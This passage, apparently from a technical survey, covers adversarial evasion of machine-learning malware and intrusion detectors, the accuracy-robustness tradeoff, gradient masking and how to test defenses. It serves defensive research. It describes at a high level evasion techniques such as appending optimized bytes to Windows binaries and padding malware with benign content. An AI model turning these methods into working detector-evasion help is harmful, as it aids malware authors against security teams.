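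Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. They added that attacks which neither teach a model useful features nor transfer to other models strengthen the link between teaching and transfer. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of a given detector's weakness comes from useful features and how much from flaws specific to that detector. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still treats the two kinds of attack as separate, and calls those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights "adversarial bugs".

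Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some are entangled with robust features and so are less strange than they look. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that fragile features become largely useless to networks trained with self-supervised methods, which makes them look more like shortcuts specific to ordinary classifier training. It also finds that removing them from the data does not make a model fully robust.

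Security teams need different precautions for the two causes. An attacker who can't see the detector can find shared fragile features by attacking a surrogate, and retraining on similar data will bring those features back. A bug in one set of weights is of little use to an attacker without access to that model, and retraining may remove it. This difference could explain two seemingly conflicting results: PDF attacks worked almost as well through a surrogate, but flow attacks lost most of their effect after a day's retraining. Neither experiment separated the causes, so this explanation is only a guess.

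### Detectors that read raw bytes

A detector that reads a program's raw bytes has an enormous number of inputs, many of which an attacker can change freely. The best-known example is MalConv, a convolutional network for Windows programs. Byte values are codes, not quantities, so MalConv first maps each byte to a learned list of eight numbers. It then runs 128 filters over the file in windows of 500 bytes, keeps only each filter's strongest response, and uses those 128 values to compute the probability that the file is malicious. The position of a response doesn't matter, so junk at the end of a file can affect the result as much as the program's code.

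Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, trained their own copy of MalConv on half of a collection of 9,195 malicious and 4,000 benign programs, with an input limit of one million bytes. It detected an average of 84.7% of the malware across three random splits. They then took 200 malicious test files and appended up to 10,000 bytes to each, which leaves the program's behavior unchanged. Because a byte's value can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, they computed the gradient for the eight numbers that represent each byte and chose a byte whose representation lay in roughly that direction.

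With 10,000 appended bytes, 60% of the files evaded the network. The same number of random bytes had little effect, as expected from the comparison with coin-flip noise. The successful padding wasn't subtle. In the example Kolosnjaji and colleagues examined, it repeated a small group of byte values. They describe the change as under 1% of the network's input, but the average file was 339,803 bytes, so 10,000 bytes is closer to 3% of a typical file. The network also missed about 15% of unaltered malware, so the attack may account for somewhat less than the full 60%.

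They acknowledge that their small dataset and shorter input may have made evasion easier. But they added their bytes at the end of the file, where the gradient was much smaller than near the start, and this made evasion harder.

Demetrio and colleagues followed this up in 2020 by changing other parts of the file that Windows ignores or can load from a new position. They compared MalConv with a deeper convolutional network that records where patterns occur, and with gradient-boosted trees that use 2,381 expert-chosen features, such as imported functions and header properties. All three models were trained on EMBER, a public dataset of 1.1 million samples. The detection rates below are for unaltered files at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

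| Detector | Input | Detection rate | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | First 1 MB of the file | 92% | Most of them, including padding |
| Deeper network (ReLU) | First 100 KB of the file | 95% | Mainly changes to the header and shifted content |
| Boosted trees | 2,381 engineered features | 96% | Only padding with content from benign programs |

Padding mostly failed against the deeper network because it fell beyond the first 100 KB, which was all the network read. Replacing the ReLU units with linear ones made little difference to robustness. Training on 16.3 million files instead of 1.1 million made the deeper network easier to evade with gradients but harder to evade by random search.

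As with the shallow PDF network, the failure of a gradient-based attack on MalConv did not show that the detector was robust. The attack shifted a program's first section and filled the gap with optimized bytes, but it had little effect because the gradient there was mostly zero. A gradient-free search with up to 3,000 queries succeeded in the same place.

The boosted trees had the highest detection rate, and attacks transferred from the networks had no effect on them. Demetrio and colleagues attribute this resistance to the features, which are based mostly on imports, headers and other properties and barely change when a few thousand bytes are altered. But the trees also faced an easier test, because gradient attacks can't run on them directly and the transferred files had been optimized against models with quite different inputs. The one attack that worked on the trees padded the malware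 with material from benign programs, much as the Cylance bypass had.

These results describe the detectors of their time, tested on only 104 malicious files. The comparison also changes the model and its inputs together, so it doesn't show whether the difference comes from the trees or the engineered features. A neural network trained on the same 2,381 features would have helped to separate the two.

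## Whether accuracy and evasion resistance must conflict

The boosted trees in the Windows malware comparison were both the most accurate detector and the hardest to evade. Image researchers have more often found that more accurate models are easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports this general pattern in attacks on 18 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. No detector can avoid this conflict if the data cause it, but a better method might remove it if it comes from how people build and train models. Theorists have proved results supporting each possibility, and both can be true because they assume different things about the data.

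### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed data for which the conflict is unavoidable. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1)

In the second line, each of the other d features equals the label times a small number η, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let +1 stand for malicious, and let p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The strong feature x₁ then matches the label 95% of the time, while the sign of any one weak feature matches it only 51.2% of the time.

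Averaging the 10,000 weak features keeps the center at 0.03y but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The center is then three standard deviations from zero, so the average's sign matches y 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature moves the center of their average to −0.03y, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The attacker can't flip the strong feature's sign, because that would take a change of more than 1.

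| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Both classifiers are linear, so the difference comes entirely from which features carry weight. Ordinary training puts the weight on the fragile ones. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a linear SVM with a weight vector of length 1 has over 99% accuracy on clean data and under 1% accuracy when attacked, for p up to 0.975 and slightly stronger weak features (η of at least 0.04 when d = 10,000). Training the same SVM against the attack puts all the weight on the strong feature.

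The result depends heavily on the budget. At ε = 0.01, the average is still 97.7% accurate, which is better than the strong feature, and the two are equally accurate at about ε = 0.0135. The result also depends on how many features the attacker controls. An attacker who can move only 1,000 of the weak features by 0.06 shifts the average by 0.006, which leaves it 99.2% accurate.

### Why no classifier can have both

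A cleverer classifier might combine the strong feature with the weak ones and get the best of each. Tsipras and colleagues proved that this is impossible here. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the attacker can move every feature by ε ≥ 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs from both classes that the classifier labels correctly after the attack. For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound on robust accuracy is also 95%, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

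The proof works because a shift of 2η gives one class's weak features exactly the distribution of the other's. If a malicious input's strong feature is correct, then after the attack that feature still points to malicious, but the weak features look benign. The classifier can't distinguish this input from a benign one whose strong feature is wrong. This combination occurs in 5% of clean inputs, where the classifier should follow the weak features, and in 95% of attacked inputs, where it should follow the strong one. Losing one percentage point of clean accuracy on these inputs can therefore raise robust accuracy by up to 19 points.

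The theorem applies to every classifier, however complex, and holds even with unlimited training data. But it assumes a strong feature that is sometimes wrong, classes that overlap because of noise, and an attacker who can shift all the weak features far enough in either direction.

It also lets the attacker alter inputs of both classes, but nobody disguises benign files to get past a malware detector. The same reasoning gives a bound when only malicious inputs change. To catch the disguised malware, the detector must flag benign files whose strong feature is wrong. With a false-positive rate of α, its robust detection rate is at most 19α, which is 19% at a 1% false-positive rate and 1.9% at 0.1%. The strong feature alone catches 95% of the malware but also flags 5% of benign files, too many for most security teams to tolerate. The conflict is therefore worse for a detector than the accuracy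 figures suggest.

Some real data have this structure. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. When they used only the pixels most strongly correlated with the label, ordinary training produced a fairly robust classifier. Adding weakly correlated pixels raised its clean accuracy but made it easier to fool. They give a rule of thumb that a feature helps a linear model under attack only if the absolute value of its average product with the label, E[y · xᵢ], is at least the attacker's budget, ε. In the example above, the weak features have an average product of 0.03, which is half of ε.

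The conflict also appears in newer kinds of models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that learn to classify from labeled examples supplied with the input. It proves that robust training lowers these models' accuracy on clean inputs, even with infinitely many training tasks and examples.

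### Errors near the boundary

A classifier can get an attacked input wrong for two reasons. Either it was already wrong about the original, or it was right but the original lay close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push it across. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

robust error = natural error + boundary error

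Natural error is the error rate on unaltered inputs. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary. For detector A's 200 malicious files, the natural error was 10 files (5%) and the attack flipped another 70 (35%), which add up to the 40% that A missed after the attack. (The attack might not have found every file within reach of the boundary, so the true boundary error could be higher.)

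This equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a conflict. A classifier with no natural error may have a large boundary error or none, depending on where it draws the boundary. A conflict arises only when no boundary would keep both errors low. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example with one feature between 0 and 1. They cut this range into strips of width ε and label the strips alternately positive and negative. A classifier that follows the strips has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50%, but its robust error is also only 50% because an attack can't change its answer.

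The example works because the strips touch. If gaps of more than 2ε separated them, a classifier could put each boundary in the middle of a gap and make no errors of either kind.

### When the classes lie far apart

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) generalized this observation. If every possible input of one class lies at least 2r from every possible input of the other, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class labels all of them correctly, even after any change smaller than r. This is because a changed input is less than r from its own class and therefore more than r from the other.

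To see whether real images meet the condition, they measured the smallest distance between training images of different classes, in the max norm:

| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. All four distances are more than twice the budget, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict in image classification comes from current training methods, not from the data.

 

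The distances alone are not enough to support that conclusion. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they measured only the images in the datasets, whereas the theorem concerns every input that could occur. This difference matters a great deal when inputs have many features. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the model with one strong and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature has its own noise, so any two inputs differ a lot in at least one of them, and the closest pair with different labels will almost certainly be more than 4 apart. That is over 60 times the attacker's budget of 0.06, yet no classifier for these data is both accurate and robust.

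Their training experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly labeled about 93% of its training images under attack but only 43.5% of test images. On SVHN, they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, to a robust training method. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Since both rose, the data did not force a strict tradeoff at that point. Ordinary training with dropout still had the best clean accuracy, at 96.66%.

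### Robustness can take more data

A network that resists attacks on its training images but not on new ones may have been trained on too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning, even when a robust and accurate classifier exists.

Suppose each of 10,000 features has a mean of +1 for malicious inputs and −1 for benign ones, with noise of standard deviation 5. A crude learner uses the feature values of a single malicious example as the weights of a linear model. New malicious inputs then score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so nearly all are correctly scored above zero. But noise in the example inflates the weights, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each feature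 by up to ε = 0.25 can therefore lower the score by a quarter of that sum, or about 10,200, and roughly half of the malicious inputs evade detection. If the learner averages four examples instead, much of the noise cancels. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the model still labels over 99.9% of the attacked inputs correctly.

For data of this kind, Schmidt and colleagues showed that one training example can be enough for 1% error on clean inputs, while the number needed for robustness grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d. At a fixed ε, going from 100 features to 10,000 multiplies that number by about ten. No learning algorithm can improve on this growth by more than a logarithmic factor. A malware team with plenty of old samples but only a few from a new family may face the same gap.

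Results on CIFAR-10 fit this account. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a network to 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy with ε = 8/255. The same network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. In an undated copy of the RobustBench leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, the top model is from 2023 and has 93.27% clean and 71.07% robust accuracy. It was trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images. The two robust figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 2023 figure comes from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Newer models may have since done better.

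*VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust CIFAR-10 models are still 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture. The highest robust accuracy it reports is 64%, below the leaderboard's 71.07%, so the two lists evidently cover different models. For ImageNet, with ε = 4/255, *VanillaBench* lists a model with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

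### Do malicious and benign inputs lie far apart?

Detectors need less separation between classes than image classifiers do, because attackers alter only malicious inputs. If no benign input is among those an attacker could produce from malware, a detector could flag all of those inputs without flagging anything benign.

Even this weaker condition fails when the features discard too much information. For example, if the features are keyword counts, a malicious and a benign PDF with the same counts are at distance zero. Network traffic is even harder to separate, because an upload of stolen files and a nightly backup can have the same duration, port and byte counts. Attackers also try to make malicious samples resemble benign ones, which doesn't happen in ordinary image datasets such as photographs of cats and dogs.

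The usual small perturbation budgets can hide this problem. Padding taken from benign programs got malware past the boosted trees, and in *Pick Two*, a set of lecture slides on malware detection, Demetrio describes a similar problem with signed certificates. Certificates are more common in legitimate programs, so attaching one to malware can make it look legitimate to a feature-based model. These changes are easy for the attacker to make but large in feature space, so a separation of twice some small ε does not protect against them.

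Yang and colleagues warn that curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security, and they mention identifying criminal activity as a task that needs a broader notion of robustness. Their image measurements don't show whether malware or traffic data are separated. A team can check its own data by finding, for each malicious input, the smallest allowed change that gives it the features of a known benign one. A small change would reveal a real conflict, but finding only large ones would be weak reassurance, for the same reason that 50,000 samples of the artificial data looked well separated.

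In problem space, accuracy and evasion resistance need not conflict, at least in principle. Disguised malware that still does harm is still malware, so a perfect analyst who worked out what each file does would be both accurate and impossible to evade. However, this analysis may be far harder than counting keywords.

### Robustness can take a more complex model

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proves that a robust classifier can require far more computation than an accurate one. In one construction, each input contains a string of bits z and an extra feature that reveals the label. The label is g(z), where g takes an enormous amount of computation to evaluate. A trivial classifier that reads the extra feature is always right on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can erase that feature with a small change, and then the only way to find the label is to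 compute g. A classifier that does so is robust, but any classifier that runs much faster does little better than guessing under attack.

His other construction concerns linear models. Each feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability 0.51. With 40,000 features, their sum is typically 800 toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of 200, so a linear classifier is almost always right. An attacker who can move each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 20,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable on these data, but rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up undoes the attack. Schmidt and colleagues similarly found that rounding removed the need for extra examples when features were binary.

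Rounding would do little for a real detector with yes-or-no features. It removes fractional changes, which cannot occur in an actual file, but does not stop an attacker from flipping a feature from 0 to 1 by adding a permission to an app. The construction still refutes the general claim that a simpler model must be more robust.

Mądry and colleagues found the same need for capacity in practice. When they trained a very small network on MNIST against projected gradient descent, it gave every image the same label, although ordinary training gave it good accuracy. Larger networks learned to resist the attack. A straight line may separate two sets of points but still cut through the squares that mark how far an attacker can move each point. Separating the squares can require a much more complicated boundary.

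Increasing a model's size does not by itself make it robust. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that robustness generally rose with model size under adversarial training, but that medium-sized models were the most robust without it. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), larger networks resisted simple gradient attacks better because their gradients were smaller, but were more vulnerable to a stronger optimization-based attack. Extra capacity makes a robust solution possible, but ordinary training does not specifically favor it.

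A 2026 theorem gives another reason why capacity can matter. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) considers classifiers that fit their training data better than the noise in the labels should allow, which means they have memorized some of the noise. It bounds their stability, a measure of how far inputs lie from the decision boundary. With n training examples, d features and a set F of classifiers to choose from, the main term of the bound is proportional to

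√(log|F| / (n · d))

Because log|F| grows with the number of parameters, a model that memorizes noise can be stable only if it has very many parameters. This is consistent with Nakkiran's earlier experiment, in which a network became fragile after fitting wrong labels. The theorem does not apply to a small detector that does not learn the wrong labels in its training data, and such a detector may be more robust than a larger one that has memorized them.

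## Measuring evasion resistance without being misled

After an attack, detector A still flagged 60% of the malware and detector B still flagged 80%. Those figures are only as reliable as the attack, which can fail because of how it computes its next step, even when files that evade the detector are easy to build. A detector's owner can cause this kind of failure by accident, without changing any of the detector's decisions.

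### A detector that only looks robust

Suppose the owner of the three-keyword PDF detector wants probabilities instead of raw scores. The owner passes the score g(x) through a sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))), and flags a file if p is at least 0.5, which is equivalent to g(x) being at least zero. The file with counts (2, 1, 0) scores 2.1, so p = 0.89.

Multiplying the score by 50 before the sigmoid doesn't change its sign, so every file keeps its label. Adding three /Linearized keywords still gets the file past the classifier, because its score of −0.3 becomes −15.

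A gradient attack on the new detector fails all the same. The usual loss for a malicious file is −log p, and its gradient for keyword i is

∂L/∂xᵢ = 50 · (p − 1) · wᵢ

With a scaled score of 105, p − 1 is about −2.5 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. In practice, the computed p − 1 becomes zero at much lower scores, because p rounds to exactly 1 once the scaled score passes about 17, or 0.34 on the original scale. The sign of zero is zero, so the fast gradient sign method leaves the file unchanged, and projected gradient descent does the same at every step. If every detected file originally scored above 0.34, the tester would report perfect robustness.

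This is gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to the attack even though evading inputs still exist close by. In this case, the attack works again if it differentiates the score before the sigmoid is applied. The gradient of that score is (75, −20, −40), which has the same signs as the original weights.

Something very similar happened with defensive distillation, a published defense for image classifiers. During training, it divides the inputs to the network's softmax (the sigmoid's counterpart for several classes) by a "temperature" such as 100. It removes the division when the network is in use. To fit its training labels, the network learns to make those inputs about 100 times larger. In the original tests on handwritten digits, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 cut the attack's success from 91% to 0.5%.

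In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the softmax inputs again, made two other minor changes to a standard attack and succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), confirms that the gradients had rounded to zero. An attack that used the softmax inputs succeeded every time, and the temperature did not affect how much it had to change the image of a digit. The fast gradient sign method still failed when the inputs were divided by the temperature, and this remained unexplained.

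Gradient masking can also arise without any defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to tell marked ballot bubbles from blank ones. At the attack's first step, all 1,000 test bubbles had a zero gradient on a residual network trained on clear examples, while none did on a linear SVM. The networks' outputs were so close to 0 or 1 that they rounded to exactly those values, which could easily happen to a malware detector with near-perfect training accuracy. A careless test would therefore have made the networks look more robust than the SVM just because of rounding. The SVM was still the most vulnerable model when the researchers repaired the attack and used printed ballots, with the attack succeeding about 99% of the time.

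### Seven defenses out of nine

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers stayed within each defense's own threat model and defeated six of those seven completely and the seventh partially. The two defenses that held up used forms of adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs.

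They found that the defenses disrupted gradients in three ways. Some included a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others made random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice was unreliable for the next. The rest used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded.

Thermometer encoding, an example of the rounding problem, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Under its designers' own attack, a model using it kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% with backward pass differentiable approximation, which uses the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation to compute gradients. The designers measured 80% accuracy when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, but Athalye and colleagues' attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial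 training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

There was a clue in the designers' own results, where images altered to fool a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%.

Evaluators can correct for a defense's randomness by averaging the gradient over many random choices, a technique called expectation over transformation. One defense dropped units of the network at random, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. An attack that took many steps, averaging over ten random draws at each, reduced its accuracy to zero.

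### Warning signs

Several patterns in test results suggest masking, because each involves a stronger attacker doing no better than a weaker one:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one. The iterated attack should gain from its extra steps, so it has probably got stuck.
- A transfer attack, or one that only queries the model, beats a white-box attack. The white-box attacker could have used the same method.
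- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed.
- Random changes do as well as the gradient attack, or find evading inputs that it missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points.

In the Windows malware experiment of Demetrio and colleagues, a gradient-free search evaded MalConv where the gradient attack had mostly failed. A flow detector that resists gradient attacks, such as the one in elShehaby and Matrawy's 2026 paper, therefore needs checks such as a gradient-free search before anyone credits its architecture for that resistance.

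Athalye and colleagues add that an attack with no limit on how much it can change the input should always succeed. That holds for images, since an unlimited attacker can replace a cat with a dog, but it need not hold for malware. If the attacker may only add keywords and no keyword lowers the detector's score, even unlimited additions will fail, and the detector really is robust to them. Expecting an unlimited attack to succeed against a detector makes sense only if the permitted changes can give a malicious file the features of some benign file.

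Researchers still use these checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) varies the number of attack steps from 1 to 200, varies the perturbation budget, and compares white-box with black-box attacks. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One defense did well when attackers computed gradients through the compression but collapsed when they used a substitute for it. Another held up across the attacks, and attacks using the true gradients were the strongest or close to it. At a large budget of 16/255, though, attacks using a substitute were sometimes stronger, so a model can pass at one budget and show signs of gradient masking at another.

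### Looking inside a failed attack

The warning signs come from comparing attacks. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead inspect the run of a single attack, which can save the cost of a long black-box search. They define six indicators:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the computation fails | Bypass the sigmoid, or use a smooth substitute for the faulty part |
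| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes move the loss by an average of 10% or more | Average over many such changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an evading input but returned a later one that fails | Keep the best input found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in loss | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The input fools the substitute model but not the real one | Include every part of the defense in the attack |
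| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no budget limit | Choose a different loss |

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the first two indicators on a small sample before running the full attack, because either problem would make the run worthless. Silent success turned out to be a bug in four popular attack libraries. Their versions of projected gradient descent returned the last input they reached, even if an earlier one had evaded the model.

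Fixing the flagged problems greatly lowered the measured robust accuracy. Defensive distillation fell from 95% to 1%. A defense that combined several deliberately different networks fell from 48% to 0%, mainly because the new test ran for 100 steps instead of ten.

The indicators also work on security detectors. In an attack on MalConv that left 26% of 100 malicious files detected, the final sigmoid triggered the first indicator, and 12% of the files were silent successes. The true robustness was probably below 26%, but Pintor and colleagues give no figure for a corrected attack. An attack on a linear SVM for Android malware triggered none of the indicators, as expected, since the model's gradient is the same everywhere. That attack reduced detection to 58% with five added objects and to zero with 25.

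The indicators can also give false alarms. Six published image models, most of them from a standard leaderboard, triggered the last indicator, and Pintor and colleagues called the models' evaluations unreliable. But they did not show a stronger attack within the normal budget. The result is a good reason to test those models further, though it doesn't show that they are weaker than reported.

### A test procedure

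Before testing, the team needs a threat model that lists the changes an attacker is allowed to make. The steps below draw mainly on *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), with changes to suit detectors.

1. Fix the false-positive rate. Choose the threshold on benign files that played no part in training, and keep it fixed during the attack. The attacker has to get below this threshold, which may be far from p = 0.5. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) repeats its tests at three false-positive rates.
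2. Attack the score before the sigmoid. If an attack library accepts only probabilities, wrap the model so that the library sees the score. Mahmood and colleagues had to adapt one standard loss because they had only two classes, as most detectors do.
3. Restart from several points. Carlini and colleagues report that ten random starting points work well. Double the number of steps until the success rate stops rising. There is little sense in assuming an attacker who can afford 100 steps but not 1,000.
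4. Add query-based and transfer attacks. At least one should use only the final label, since a defense can distort scores. For the transfer attack, train a surrogate on the same data without the defense, and use altered files that fool it by a wide margin. Distilled networks resisted narrow successes but not wide ones.
5. Adapt the attack to the defense. Work out why the existing attacks might fail against this detector in particular, and build one that avoids the problem.
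6. Check that the altered inputs are valid. Round counts to whole numbers, rebuild the file or flow, extract its features again and confirm that it still does its job. An attack that barely succeeds with fractional counts may fail after rounding, in which case the tester should search nearby whole numbers before recording a failure.
7. Plot the detection rate against the budget, from zero up to the point where detection collapses or the permitted changes run out. Count a file as detected only if it survived every attack.

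Counting a file as detected only if it stays flagged under every attack can lower the measured detection rate considerably. Suppose detector A flags 190 of 200 malicious files before any attack. A gradient attack disguises 50 of them and a query attack disguises 45, with 25 files common to both. The gradient attack alone leaves 140 files flagged, or 70%. But 70 different files evaded at least one attack, leaving 120 flagged under both, so the robust detection rate is at most 60%.

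Step 4 also needs a high query limit. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that two query attacks, limited to 5,000 and 3,000 queries, succeeded against its malware defense 24.3% and 18.7% of the time. It takes the similar results across attack types as a sign of genuine robustness. But Carlini and colleagues note that black-box attacks on images may well need more than 100,000 queries. A low limit may be realistic for an outside attacker, but it is a weak check for masking.

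### Adapting the attack

A team can automate most of this procedure, but not step 5. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that defeated thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and no single strategy would have worked against all of them.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls testing with AutoAttack an unwritten rule. AutoAttack is a useful minimum test, but its component attacks can fail on an unusual model. Pintor and colleagues ran two of these attacks against a defense that rejects suspicious images. One reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 3%, while the other couldn't get around the rejections and left it at 68%.

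The drift-adaptive malware study shows that a low success rate can be hard to interpret. Its attack searches through possible changes to a program, guided by the detector's responses, and evaded one detector only 13% of the time on average. The study first tested the attack on a copy of MalConv, where it succeeded over 90% of the time, so a bug in the attack does not explain the low rate. The study attributes the rate to the detector's architecture, which it describes as an implicit defense because it gives the search little signal to follow. That protects against this particular search, but masking also produces a weak signal, so the 13% is not good evidence that evading files are rare.

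*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defense that distorts the scores query attacks rely on. It tests the defense with two adaptive attacks and reports the worse result, which is good practice. One of the attacks averages repeated answers, which removes random noise but not a fixed distortion. The defense held up better than two alternatives, but if it leaves the labels unchanged, an attack that uses only the labels would be a more demanding test.

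Defenses for language models raise the same difficulty, since resistance to known attacks does not establish resistance to an attack designed for the defense.

### What a test can prove

An attack that succeeds on a file proves that the file can evade the detector. An attack that fails on a file proves nothing about it, because a better attack might succeed. The share of malicious files still flagged after an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust detection rate. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can alter the detector's decision on a given file, so the share of malicious files that are both flagged and certified is a lower bound:

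certified rate ≤ true robust detection rate ≤ rate after attack

For detector A, the attacks left 120 of 200 malicious files flagged. If a certification method could prove that 70 of those 120 can't be altered to evade detection, the true detection rate under attack would lie between 35% and 60%, since a different attack might still succeed on the other 50. The 95% first measured for defensive distillation was also a valid upper bound, but it was too high to be useful.

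Upper bounds alone cannot rank two detectors. B may have scored 80% to A's 60% because it is harder to evade or because the attack suited it badly. To prove that B is better, the team would need a certified rate for B above 60%. Without one, the comparison depends on whether the testers worked as hard to adapt an attack to B as they did to A.

Certificates also have limits. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues found that proofs were often practical only for networks designed with them in mind, and that verifying even a modest ordinary network could take too much computation. The best unproven defenses also had far higher estimated robustness than anyone could certify. For tree ensembles, an exact search can sometimes determine robustness. A certificate covers only the files tested and the changes within the stated budget. For example, a proof that adding any ten keywords cannot disguise last month's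 malware does not cover adding eleven, or next month's files.

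## Choosing between linear, shallow and deep models

Teams that want a detector that is hard to evade often hear that they should choose a simple model. "Simple" can mean a linear model instead of a neural network, one hidden layer instead of five, a stronger penalty on large weights, or fewer input features. These choices have different effects, and several of the best-known experiments change two or three of them at once.

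### Spreading the weight in a linear model

It is easy to calculate what an attacker has to do to evade a linear detector. Suppose a malicious app has ten suspicious yes-or-no features, each adding its weight to the score, and the detector flags any app that scores 3 or more. The two sets of weights below both give the app a score of 7. The attacker removes the features with the largest weights first.

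| Weights | Score after removing 1 feature | After 2 | After 5 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 2.5 and eight of 0.25 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| Ten of 0.7 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 |

The app evades the first detector after two removals and the second after six, although both initially gave it the same score. In general, an attacker who can change K yes-or-no features can lower a linear score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, which is never more than K times the largest absolute weight. Capping the largest weight therefore limits how much each change can lower the score.

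Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied this idea to DREBIN, the linear SVM for Android apps. An ordinary SVM chooses its weights w and its constant b by minimizing

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ g(xᵢ))

The first term penalizes large weights. The second penalizes training apps that the model gets wrong or only just gets right, and C sets the balance between the two. The secured version, Sec-SVM, minimizes the same quantity but requires every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound. To choose the bounds, Demontis and colleagues tried several pairs and kept the one with the highest value of

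detection rate without attack + 0.01 × average detection rate under attack

Both rates were measured at a 1% false-positive rate. Because the factor was only 0.01, the procedure gave up little ordinary detection in exchange for security.

The data contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. In each of ten runs, the detectors were trained on 30,000 apps, using the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features. The simulated attacker knew every weight and changed the features with the largest weights first, deleting suspicious ones from an app's code and adding ones that looked benign. The attacker could not delete entries from the manifest, because the app might stop working.

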